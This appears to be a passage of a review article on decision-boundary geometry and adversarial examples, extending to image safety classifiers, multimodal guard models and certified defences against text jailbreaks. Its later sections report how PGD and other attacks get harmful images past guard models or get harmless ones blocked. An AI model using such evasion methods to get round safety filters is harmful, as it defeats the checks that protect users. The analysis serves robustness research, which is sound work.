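Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets, but Paiton and colleagues argue that these pockets are not isolated from one another. If each of the 50 directions led to a separate small pocket, most directions between them would miss every pocket, and the distance to the boundary would jump. Instead, the distance changed smoothly in most cases, although for a few photographs the boundary was much further away between the directions. This smoothness is also evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

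The "low-probability" part of the description is accurate, because 50 directions are a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space. Random noise is spread over all the dimensions, so only about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length falls within the subspace. The noise would need a length of about 2, or nine brightness steps per pixel value, to move a photograph 0.25 within the subspace. A network can therefore tolerate moderate noise even though its boundary is very close in dozens of directions.

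This calculation also provides a check on how completely the boundary surrounds a photograph. If the boundary were about equally close in every direction within the 50-dimensional subspace, noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial change should often change the label, because it would move the photograph 1.3 times the shortest distance within the subspace. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random changes per image from a ball of that radius, and at least one changed the label for only 41% of the images. A flat boundary would give a far lower percentage, but a boundary that was close throughout the subspace should give nearly 100%. Their networks separated only two classes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the boundary is close in many directions and far away in many others.

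In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) study attackers who can search only within a small subspace. They define a subspace's fooling rate as the share of inputs whose label the attacker can change by moving them at most ε within that subspace. For a flat boundary, they turn the square-root law of Fawzi and colleagues into a minimum fooling rate that holds for nearly every random subspace.

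Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with normally distributed data and a flat boundary through the middle. With 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies at a distance of about 55 from the centre. An attacker restricted to 55 random directions, with a budget of about 7.4, can still change the label of at least 68% of the points on one side. They prove a similar bound for smooth networks with curved boundaries, though the attacker may need twice the budget.

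The theory helps explain why some attacks succeed while changing very little of an image. In one cited experiment, an attack altered as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 in ImageNet pictures and succeeded more than 98% of the time. The square-root law implies that this change would have to be about nine times as long as the shortest change that fools the classifier, which is still small if the boundary is close enough.

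Paiton and colleagues found a separate subspace of 50 directions for each photograph, and their results do not show whether one photograph's directions would work on another. Dohmatob and colleagues instead study subspaces that an attacker fixes in advance for all inputs. They prove that a small fixed subspace can have a high fooling rate if the directions leading straight to the boundary are similar for many inputs.

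### How the boundary bends

The boundary must bend in order to be close in so many perpendicular directions, and Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply it bends at the points where adversarial changes cross it. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, and 3,071 numbers called principal curvatures describe its shape near a point. Each is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in a particular direction, with a positive sign if the boundary curves around the photograph and a negative sign if it curves away.

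They tested their formula on spheres, for which the right answer is known, and found that two formulas from earlier papers gave wrong values for them. Curvature depends on second derivatives, so they trained new networks with a smooth activation function (the non-linear step between layers). They used 50 photographs and ten directions for each.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. In the standard network, the average curvature tended to be negative. The boundary bent more sharply near adversarial examples than halfway between two test photographs. It also bent more sharply within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter.

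A boundary can have negative curvature and still be close on many sides, like the walls of a room that bulge inwards. Each wall is near at its bulge and bends away from there, so the corners are further off. This shape would also explain why the boundary distance varied more between the 50 directions in the standard network than in the adversarially trained one. Other shapes are possible, since the measurements cover only ten points per photograph.

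Under the dimpled manifold model, the curvature should instead be positive along the manifold and close to zero in most other directions, because each dent is a shallow bowl when seen from the image. The negative average does not rule this out, because an average over 3,071 directions could be negative even if a few dozen values were positive. The results for adversarial subspaces don't settle the question either, because those directions probably lead mostly off the manifold. Researchers could test the prediction by applying the same method, which works in any chosen subspace, to the on-manifold directions that an autoencoder estimates.

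Adversarial training also flattens the boundary, which is harder to reconcile with the model. If training moves the bottom of each dent further from its image and the images stay fixed, the dents get deeper and the boundary should bend more sharply. The sheet in Shamir and colleagues' illustration also has only one vertical direction, so it gives no reason to expect a close boundary in dozens of perpendicular directions. A version with ten classes and thousands of off-manifold dimensions might, but it would need to explain where those directions come from.

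### Noise around adversarial examples

An experiment with random noise also suggests that the boundary bulges towards natural images. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to natural and adversarial images. They define an image's 0.7-persistence as the noise level up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label.

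For goldfinch photographs from ImageNet, the persistence of natural images was about three times that of adversarial ones in AlexNet and thirteen times in VGG16. This difference alone is weak evidence about the boundary's shape, since an adversarial image usually lies only just past the boundary. A more informative test measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird. Persistence dropped sharply at the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about the same at equal distances on either side. The drop suggests that the "indigo bunting" region is narrow there, with "goldfinch" or other labels around it, which fits a boundary that bulges towards the goldfinch.

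In the most accurate convolutional network tested on MNIST, natural digits tolerated much more noise than adversarial change. Their average persistence was 0.79 per pixel, while the average adversarial change was only 0.10 per pixel. A flat boundary at the distance the attack suggests would give a persistence of about 5.3, far higher than the measured value. However, noise of 0.79 per pixel moves a digit far from where it started, so this is weak evidence about the boundary's shape close to the digit.

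Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight paths cross the boundary. They located each crossing point precisely, then found thousands of boundary points around it to estimate the boundary's orientation there. Both paths between two test images and paths from a test image to an adversarial one tended to cross at a slant, but the adversarial paths crossed closer to a right angle.

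Boundary tilting would produce slanted crossings, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the slant may be related to a network's vulnerability. But we should expect a slant in high-dimensional space anyway, because a random line in 3,072 dimensions typically meets a flat surface at an angle of about 1°. Adversarial paths should cross at closer to a right angle, because the attack searches for a short route. Showing that training had tilted the boundary would require comparing the crossing angles on lines between test images with those for an untilted boundary. Without that comparison, the angles fit several of the geometric accounts.

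### Boundary distance during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance to the boundary during training, which they believed nobody had done before. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured the distance for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after each epoch. They also mention CIFAR-10 experiments but left the results for a later version.

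They estimated distances with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes. If the attack failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again.

The average distance to the decision boundary was very small before training and jumped during the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. Distances were about the same for training and test images. With adversarial training, the average fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose a little on MNIST.

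These results complicate the evidence for clinging. The average distance to the boundary stopped falling after a few epochs in Shamir and colleagues' network, but Mickisch and colleagues found that it kept falling in theirs even when accuracy hardly changed. They still doubt that overfitting is the cause, because much of the fall happened while test error was improving. They also reject the idea that the networks were too small to keep the boundary further away, because adversarial training increased the distance in the same networks.

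Wrongly labelled images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly labelled ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training moves the boundary towards images the network gets wrong. When the boundary passes one of these images, the network labels it correctly, but the image is still very close to the boundary. Training would therefore keep adding correctly labelled images that an attacker can get mislabelled with a tiny change. The researchers note that this does not explain the whole trend, because other correctly labelled images also moved closer to the boundary.

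The trend is based on upper bounds, so the falling average could partly mean that DeepFool became better at finding short changes as training progressed. The researchers acknowledge the need to check DeepFool's distances with other attacks or with methods that prove a minimum distance.

### The amount of boundary near the data

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured how much decision boundary lies near the training images. A boundary that folds back and forth takes up more space than a smooth one. They picked 100,000 random points around the training images and counted how many were within a distance ε of the boundary. A thin layer extending ε on either side of a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's size, so the share of points in the layer is roughly proportional to the amount of boundary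 in that region.

They applied this to networks with different rates of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off part of the network at each step. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest at dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3. Halfway between classes, the amount of boundary generally increased with dropout. Simpler, fully connected networks gave less consistent results.

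This need not contradict the 2020 study by Mickisch and colleagues, in which accuracy rose as the boundary moved closer. That study followed individual networks through training, while Burfitt and colleagues compared trained networks with different settings. The 2020 study also measured distance to the boundary, whereas Burfitt and colleagues measured how much boundary lay near random points around training images. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, those points differed from a training image by up to 0.05 in every pixel value. A typical point was therefore about 1.6 from the image in L2 distance, more than six times the budget of 0.25 that fooled the standard network of Paiton and colleagues on 98% of photographs. A network with very little boundary near the random points could still have a boundary within 0.25 of every photograph, so boundary volume cannot replace a curve of attack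 success.

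## How close is it in image safety classifiers?

The measurements so far come mostly from object-recognition networks. An image safety classifier, by contrast, chooses between only two labels, one of its errors may do far more harm than the other, and its operator can move the boundary by changing a single number. For the filters researchers have tested, published attacks show that the boundary is close to most images. However, most of the figures come from only one or two attack budgets, and those that make the filters look most robust may only reflect weak attacks.

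### Two labels and a broad harmless class

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who wants any wrong label can cross the nearest of nine boundaries. A filter has only one, but this doesn't necessarily leave more room around each picture, because that boundary has to separate each kind of harmful picture from its own harmless lookalikes. The label "harmless" covers landscapes, receipts, cartoons and everything else that no policy forbids, while "harmful" often combines things that look nothing alike.

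People also disagree about where the boundary belongs. For *UnsafeBench*, a preprint they later revised, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 12,932 pictures and labelled them by hand using eleven categories of harm, from hate and violence to spam. They set aside 2,786 that they could not judge, leaving 6,098 safe pictures and 4,048 unsafe ones. Their labels had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If people are unsure how to label a picture, a boundary close to it is not necessarily a flaw.

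Image safety classifiers differ in how they balance missing harmful pictures against flagging harmless ones. In the hate category, the open classifier Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

Commercial services also differ in how many unaltered images they flag. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three services on the same 1,000 images from LSPD, a dataset for training pornography detectors. OpenAI's service flagged 91.2%, Amazon's 96.2% and Google's 98.5%. The study then attacks only the images that each service flagged, so all three start with a detection rate of 100%. To find out how many harmful images get through, an operator must also count those missed before any attack, which were 8.8% for OpenAI's service.

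### What moving the threshold does

We can estimate the boundary distance of a single picture from its score s(x), the threshold t and the gradient ∇s(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. If the score changes at a steady rate on the way to the boundary, then

boundary distance ≈ |s(x) − t| / ‖∇s(x)‖.

This is the formula for the linear filter, with the gradient in place of the weights.

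The estimate depends on whether the score is expressed as a probability or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so its gradient is tiny for pictures the filter is sure about. If a filter gives a picture a probability of 0.99, the threshold is 0.5, and the log-odds change at a constant rate as the picture changes, the formula gives the right distance when applied to the log-odds but almost eleven times that distance when applied to the probability.

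The table uses log-odds for two imaginary pictures, a harmful one with a score of 0.99 and a harmless one with a score of 0.02. It assumes that shifting every pixel value by one brightness step in the worst direction changes the log-odds by 2.

| Threshold | Distance from the harmful picture, in brightness steps | Distance from the harmless picture, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
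| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 nearly triples the harmful picture's distance from the boundary but cuts the harmless picture's distance by more than two-thirds. The two distances always add up to about 4.2 steps, because the threshold only changes how a fixed gap is divided between them. An attacker with a budget of eight steps could change either picture's label at any of these thresholds.

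In a deep network, the two distances don't necessarily add up to a constant, but changing the threshold never increases both or decreases both, because every picture that passes at a low threshold also passes at a higher one.

Each rule added to a filter can similarly move the boundary away from harmful pictures and towards harmless ones. The filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts and blocks it if its similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's preset threshold. An attacker therefore only has to trigger the nearest rule to get a harmless picture blocked, but has to avoid all 20 at once to get a harmful picture through.

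### Seven open classifiers at one budget

Qu and colleagues attacked seven classifiers with public weights. Four of them, Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW_Detector (NSFW means "not safe for work") and the Stable Diffusion filter, build on the image-text model CLIP. A fifth, NudeNet, is a smaller network trained from scratch on about 160,000 pictures. The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are general-purpose vision-language models that answer written questions about a picture.

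For each classifier, the test used three random draws of 500 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The budget was 0.01 in the L-infinity norm, or about two and a half brightness steps. The test covered random Gaussian noise and three gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool could take up to 100. The table gives the average accuracy on real-world pictures from the web.

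| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |

The first five classifiers labelled almost every noisy picture correctly, because random changes to the score mostly cancel out. They mislabelled almost every picture that PGD altered, and their accuracy under PGD was again at most 0.3% on AI-generated pictures. Therefore, at least 99.7% of the pictures these classifiers labelled correctly lie within 0.01 of the boundary.

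The samples mix harmful and harmless pictures, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two. This hardly matters for these five classifiers, because so few pictures survived the attacks that the boundary must be close to both kinds.

The early saturation fits the geometric accounts, but results at a single budget do not show how steeply success rises before it levels off, so the typical distance to the boundary could be 0.001 or 0.008. For a 224 by 224 picture, a budget of 0.01 allows an L2 change of up to 3.9, so the result does not show that the boundary is as close in L2 as it was in the CIFAR-10 networks of Paiton and colleagues.

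Qu and colleagues compare the classifiers by averaging the four columns, which gives Q16 an accuracy of 41.7%. That average is a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Q16's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 0.2%.

### AI-generated and restyled pictures

Under FGSM, every classifier except InstructBLIP was less accurate on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. Q16's accuracy, for example, was 49.7% on real pictures and 31.3% on generated ones. PGD fools the five conventional classifiers on nearly every picture, so its results can't reveal this difference for them. The boundary may be closer to the generated pictures, but both kinds lie within 0.01 of it.

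The researchers offer two reasons, which correspond to the two parts of the distance estimate. Classifiers tended to be less confident about generated pictures, which makes |s(x) − t| smaller. Their loss also tended to rise more when generated pictures were changed by the same amount as real ones, which suggests a larger gradient. The second reason seems to matter for NSFW_Detector. Its median confidence was about the same for real and generated pictures, but its accuracy under FGSM was 60.3% on real pictures and 45.1% on generated ones.

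Some classifiers also missed more generated pictures without any attack. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the missed pictures had an artistic style, so they tested whether style alone could cause a miss. They took realistic harmful photographs that Q16, NudeNet or NSFW_Detector had caught and used an image generator to give them a painted look at six strengths. They removed examples whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs, each with six painted versions. The classifiers generally caught fewer of the painted versions as the style became stronger.

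A painted version may differ from the photograph by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, although the paper doesn't report the distances. It also looks like an ordinary picture, and nobody searched for a change that would fool the classifier. These errors therefore suggest that classifiers trained only on photographs haven't learned to recognise the same content in other styles. They have little to do with a boundary that runs close to the data, and moving the boundary a few brightness steps away from the photographs would probably not fix them. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether harmful content is still harmful as a painting.

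### Vision-language classifiers

LLaVA and InstructBLIP look far more robust than the conventional classifiers under PGD, keeping between 47% and 71% accuracy across real and generated pictures. But DeepFool reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy on real pictures to 16.3%, so at least 84% of those pictures lie within 0.01 of the boundary. PGD left InstructBLIP's accuracy at 47% or higher because it often failed to find misclassified images within that distance.

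LLaVA's lowest score on real pictures is 45.8%, also under DeepFool. Its true robust accuracy may be much lower, because different attacks may fool it on different pictures. Noise and the three attacks fooled it on 5.5%, 21.6%, 28.8% and 54.2% of the pictures. These shares total more than 100%, so the published figures allow any robust accuracy from 0% to 45.8%.

These models were harder to attack because their labels were produced in two steps. The vision-language model wrote an answer, and a second language model sorted it into "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". PGD followed gradients towards a chosen answer, so it searched only indirectly for a change in the final label.

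The DeepFool formula in the UnsafeBench appendix also has an error. The smallest L-infinity change that reaches a flat boundary moves every pixel value by the score's distance from the threshold, divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The appendix divides by the largest of those values instead. For the linear filter with 150,528 equal weights, this would make the step 150,528 times too long, limited only by the cap at 0.01. If the researchers' code follows the formula, their DeepFool results do not measure the smallest change. This might also explain why DeepFool did so much worse than PGD against the conventional classifiers.

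These doubts matter most for PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on their own labelled pictures. At the same budget, it kept 92.6% accuracy under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. On a separate set of AI-generated pictures, it kept 88.6% under PGD and 88.4% under DeepFool. Qu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the model much more robust.

They may be right, but the fine-tuning included no adversarial examples, and ordinary training left the boundary very close to the data in the image classifiers of the previous section. Fine-tuning may instead have made the model overconfident and so caused gradient masking, as in the defended CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein examined.

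Some simple checks would help tell these explanations apart. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran three of them on models that judge which of two images looks more like a third. They raised the budget until accuracy fell to zero, which shows that the attack works when the budget is large enough. They also increased the number of steps from 50 to 1,000, and one model's accuracy stayed at 74.3%. Adding Square Attack, which needs no gradients, fooled the model on no further images. UnsafeBench reports no such checks for PerspectiveVision, so 93% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy at 0.01.

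### An NSFW detector and a robust encoder

Croce and colleagues also attacked the detector that the organisation LAION used to help filter 176 million images out of a public dataset. It uses a CLIP encoder to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a small network to label the embedding as safe or unsafe. Without an attack, the detector correctly labelled 98.2% of safe images and 99.6% of unsafe ones. When the attacker knew both the encoder and the network and had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0% on both kinds of image.

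When the attacker knew only the encoder, the detector still caught 28.2% of the unsafe images at the same budget. The decision boundary was the same in both attacks, so the difference comes only from what the attacker knew.

They then built a detector that uses an image encoder to find the most similar picture in a small labelled collection and gives the new image the same label. The collection has 500 images in each of three classes: safe, unsafe and an intermediate class for uncertain cases. They compared an ordinary CLIP encoder with one they had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, so that a perturbed image would keep nearly the same embedding as the original.

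Under an attack at 8/255, twice the training budget, the detector with the robust encoder labelled 75.0% of unsafe images as unsafe, down from 92.2% without an attack. Another 6.4% fell into the intermediate class, and 18.6% passed as safe. The detector with the ordinary encoder labelled only 4.2% as unsafe. The next table removes the intermediate class so that the results can be compared with the LAION detector's. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection or the LAION detector's second part.

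| Detector | Unsafe images caught, no attack | Unsafe images caught, 8/255 | Safe images passed, no attack | Safe images passed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP, nearest image | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP, nearest image | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector or robust CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

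The robust detector resists the attack much better on unsafe images than on safe ones. An average over both kinds, such as the one UnsafeBench reports, would not show this difference. For an operator who mainly fears missing harmful images, greater robustness on unsafe images is better than the reverse. But an attacker could get more than 40% of safe images blocked, including the 7.8% that the detector blocks without an attack.

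The bottom row shows the results for a service that blocks an image if either detector flags it. Under attack, this catches more unsafe images but lets through only 9.3% of safe ones, since an attacker has to trip only one of the two detectors to get a safe image blocked. Croce and colleagues think losing more safe images is probably acceptable when filtering a dataset, but a service that screens its users' own photographs might find it much harder to accept.

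To get the 91.0%, they attacked the two detectors separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if either detector still flagged it. This could understate the combination's robustness, because a real attacker would need a single change that fools both, or overstate it, because neither attack had full knowledge. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the LAION detector catches nothing, so the combination would have to rely on the robust encoder.

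The same caution applies to the 75.0%, because Croce and colleagues do not report an attack on the robust detector by someone who knows the labelled collection. For the LAION detector, full knowledge lowered the figure from 28.2% to 0%. The limited attack can also miss changes that would work. Against one of the other robust encoders, the share of unsafe images caught rose from 32.2% without an attack to 36.8% with one. A perfect attacker could never raise this share, because leaving the image unchanged is always within budget. The results are good evidence that the robust encoder makes this attack harder, but they do not measure how far the boundary is from unsafe images.

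### False alarms as a goal

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe a Meta guard model that reads the text and the image in a conversation with an AI system. They tested whether attacks could make it accept harmful content. In a footnote, they write that making it reject safe content "does not seem to be a useful goal".

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect people's photographs from malicious editing. The method alters a harmless photograph so slightly that people shouldn't notice, but the safety filters of commercial image editors flag it and the editors refuse to work on it. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues report success rates of over 88% on services from OpenAI, Google and xAI, without access to the filters' weights. The filters' decision boundaries must therefore lie close enough to many harmless photographs for a faint change to cross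 them.

They developed these changes on open models. They estimate that searching on the services themselves would have cost over $50 per image, and even 1,000 queries would have taken six to eight hours.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider how an attacker could sabotage a service by posting altered photographs of pets or landscapes online. The service's guard model would then reject requests from people who innocently used them. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users might switch off safety features. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful images would make this attack easier, because it moves the decision boundary closer to harmless images.

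### Budgets for newer guard models

Chi and colleagues come closest to measuring how attack success on harmful content changes with the budget. They used PGD to attack the images in 100 harmful conversations at three L-infinity budgets. The table shows how much of this content Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled safe when judging the user's prompt and when judging the AI system's response.

| Budget | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful responses labelled safe |
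|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

Of the prompts the guard model caught before the attack, PGD got about 62% through at 8/255 and 77% at the larger budgets. Most of the rise happens by 8/255, as the geometric accounts predict, but without measurements between 0 and 8/255 we can't tell how steep it is. Both columns level off well below 100%, at least partly because the guard's input also includes text that an image attack cannot change.

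The 70% comes from only 100 conversations, so it could be off by about nine percentage points either way. The budget of 8/255 per value also permits a large total change, because Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales an image into four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels, or about 3.76 million values. If an attacker can change them all, the L2 change can reach about 61, compared with 12 on a 224 by 224 image.

Shi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guard models in the opposite direction, at 8/255 and 16/255. They used everyday images that the guards normally accept, taken from two collections of questions about pictures. The attacker had the guard's weights but could not know what a user would ask, so the table gives success rates for both the requests used to prepare the image and realistic requests the attacker had never seen. The table covers one collection, and the other gave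 similar results.

| Guard model | Known requests, 8/255 | Known requests, 16/255 | New requests, 8/255 | New requests, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.4% | 98.9% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 96.7% | 98.2% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 94.8% | 97.1% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 92.5% | 95.3% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The results for known requests are more informative about distance, because the attacker can tailor the change to the text that goes with the image. Against these guards, such attacks on harmless images succeed more than 90% of the time at 8/255, and doubling the budget adds at most about three percentage points in either collection.

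Success is lower for new requests because a single change has to work with text the attacker did not choose. A failure on a new request doesn't mean that the boundary is far from the image, since a different change might have worked. The search for a change is also imperfect. For generic questions such as what an image shows, success against LLaVA-Guard fell from 75.4% to 73.2% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

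The LLaVA-Guard result is another reason for caution about PerspectiveVision. Both are vision-language models trained on pictures that people had labelled for safety. PerspectiveVision kept about 93% accuracy in its developers' test, while Shi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-Guard succeeded about 97% of the time with known requests. Their attack had a budget three times larger, ran for 2,000 steps instead of 100, and targeted only harmless pictures. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and nobody seems to have tested the two models under the same conditions.

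Images that Shi and colleagues prepared for one guard fooled the other three at most 3.7% of the time. All four boundaries are close to harmless images, but apparently in different directions, which the researchers attribute to the guards' different image encoders. Nasery and colleagues' attack transferred much better to commercial services, perhaps because they prepared each photograph using several open models at once.

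No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a full robustness curve for an image guard model. Producing one would require estimating the smallest edit that changes each image's label at a stated threshold, separately for harmful and harmless images. Scionis and colleagues did this for object classifiers, without separating images by harm, using up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. For 1,000 images, that would mean up to 12 million passes through a guard model with billions of parameters. The attacks would also have to work on guard models that generate their verdicts as text.

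## Does the account apply to text classifiers and activation probes?

The image attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision did not change the words of each conversation. A text classifier receives only words, and text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by one brightness step. We can still define a distance to the boundary, but we have to choose whether to count edits to the words, measure changes to the numbers that represent the words, or measure changes to a model's internal state. A boundary can be close by one of these measures but too far away for an attacker to reach by another.

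### The smallest possible edit

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pixel values are also discrete, but their levels (usually 256) are ordered and finely spaced, so a pixel can get slightly brighter. A word can't change slightly in this way, for example from "knife" toward "spoon". Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the small balls researchers draw around images have no meaningful counterpart for text. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make the same point about Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues used to estimate distances for images.

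Changing a text takes at least one edit, so attack success is zero for any budget below one edit and can rise only at whole numbers of edits. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, so a good sentiment classifier should have a boundary within one edit of many reviews. Rewording a threat may change every word and leave it just as threatening.

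| Distance | Size of a change | Who can spend the budget directly |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Fewest words inserted, deleted or substituted | Anyone who can type |
| Embedding distance | L2 length of the change to the vectors that represent the tokens | Someone who can feed vectors into the model |
| Activation distance | L2 length of the change to an internal state of the model | Someone who can alter that state while the model runs |

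A decision boundary one edit away may still be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 228-word email has 11.4 million possible single-word substitutions.

### Guaranteed distances in edits

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated radius alters the label. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a method that produces edit-distance certificates by deleting random parts of the input, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classifiers with any number of labels.

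The classifier works on thousands of copies of a text. It deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability p, such as 0.9, labels what is left, and returns the most common label. If an attacker substitutes r words, all of them disappear from a share p^r of the copies, and the attack can't affect the votes of those copies. If the vote on the original text was unanimous, the label is safe as long as p^r is more than one half. More generally, the label is safe against any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to

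r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋,

where μ₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and μ₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the certified radius is five words.

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only log₀.₉(0.5), or 6.6, which rounds down to six words. *CERT-ED* reports a median radius of six at this deletion rate for both spam and unreliable news. At least half of the texts therefore received the largest radius the method can give, and the boundary could be much further from them than six words.

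Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the ceiling by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. The table compares a fixed deletion rate of 90% with their most heavily tuned version, AdaptDel+. A text with the wrong label counts as having a radius of zero. (One of the paper's tables mislabels two datasets, and the names here follow its other results.)

| Task | Average length, words | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Mean certified radius, fixed rate | Mean certified radius, AdaptDel+ |
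|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp review ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 10.69 |

Under AdaptDel+, the certified radius is over four times larger for the emails than for the film reviews, although the two are about equally long. A likely reason is that signs of spam occur throughout an email, while a few words can decide whether a review is positive.

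A certificate gives an upper bound on attack success at each edit budget, while known attacks give a lower bound. A median radius of six words means that even a perfect attacker with six edits could change the labels of at most half the test emails, which is inconsistent with attack success saturating at a very small budget. But this bound applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary filter that classifies each text once. A spammer can also change far more than twelve words. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

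An enormous number of texts lie within a few edits of a given text. For the median email in *CERT-ED*, the certified region contains more than 10³⁸ texts. If a boundary lay just outside a region of that size, an attacker could use up a very large query budget without finding it.

Cheng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a language model that either refuses or complies with a request. Instead of deleting tokens, they hide all but k of the N tokens that the attacker controls, and take a vote over many random choices. If the attacker has substituted R tokens, the share of votes in which none of them is visible is

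P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can switch at most a share 1 − P of the votes, so the label is safe if μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − P). The condition Cheng and colleagues print has 1 − 2P on the right, which is smaller by 1 and too lenient. For 100 tokens with 10 visible and a vote of 99% to 1%, the correct condition guarantees the label against 6 substitutions. Theirs would certify 35, at which point about 99% of the votes include at least one token the attacker chose. Their certification algorithm uses the same condition, so it can overstate both the certified radii and the share of prompts with a valid certificate. The success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3, which fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, is a direct measurement and does not rely on the certificate.

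*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) measures the distance to the boundary from the attack's side. It analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt. The guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed, except with some small probability. Here k describes how close the attack is to the boundary it has crossed. The defender has to estimate the small probability from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

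### Close in embedding space but out of reach

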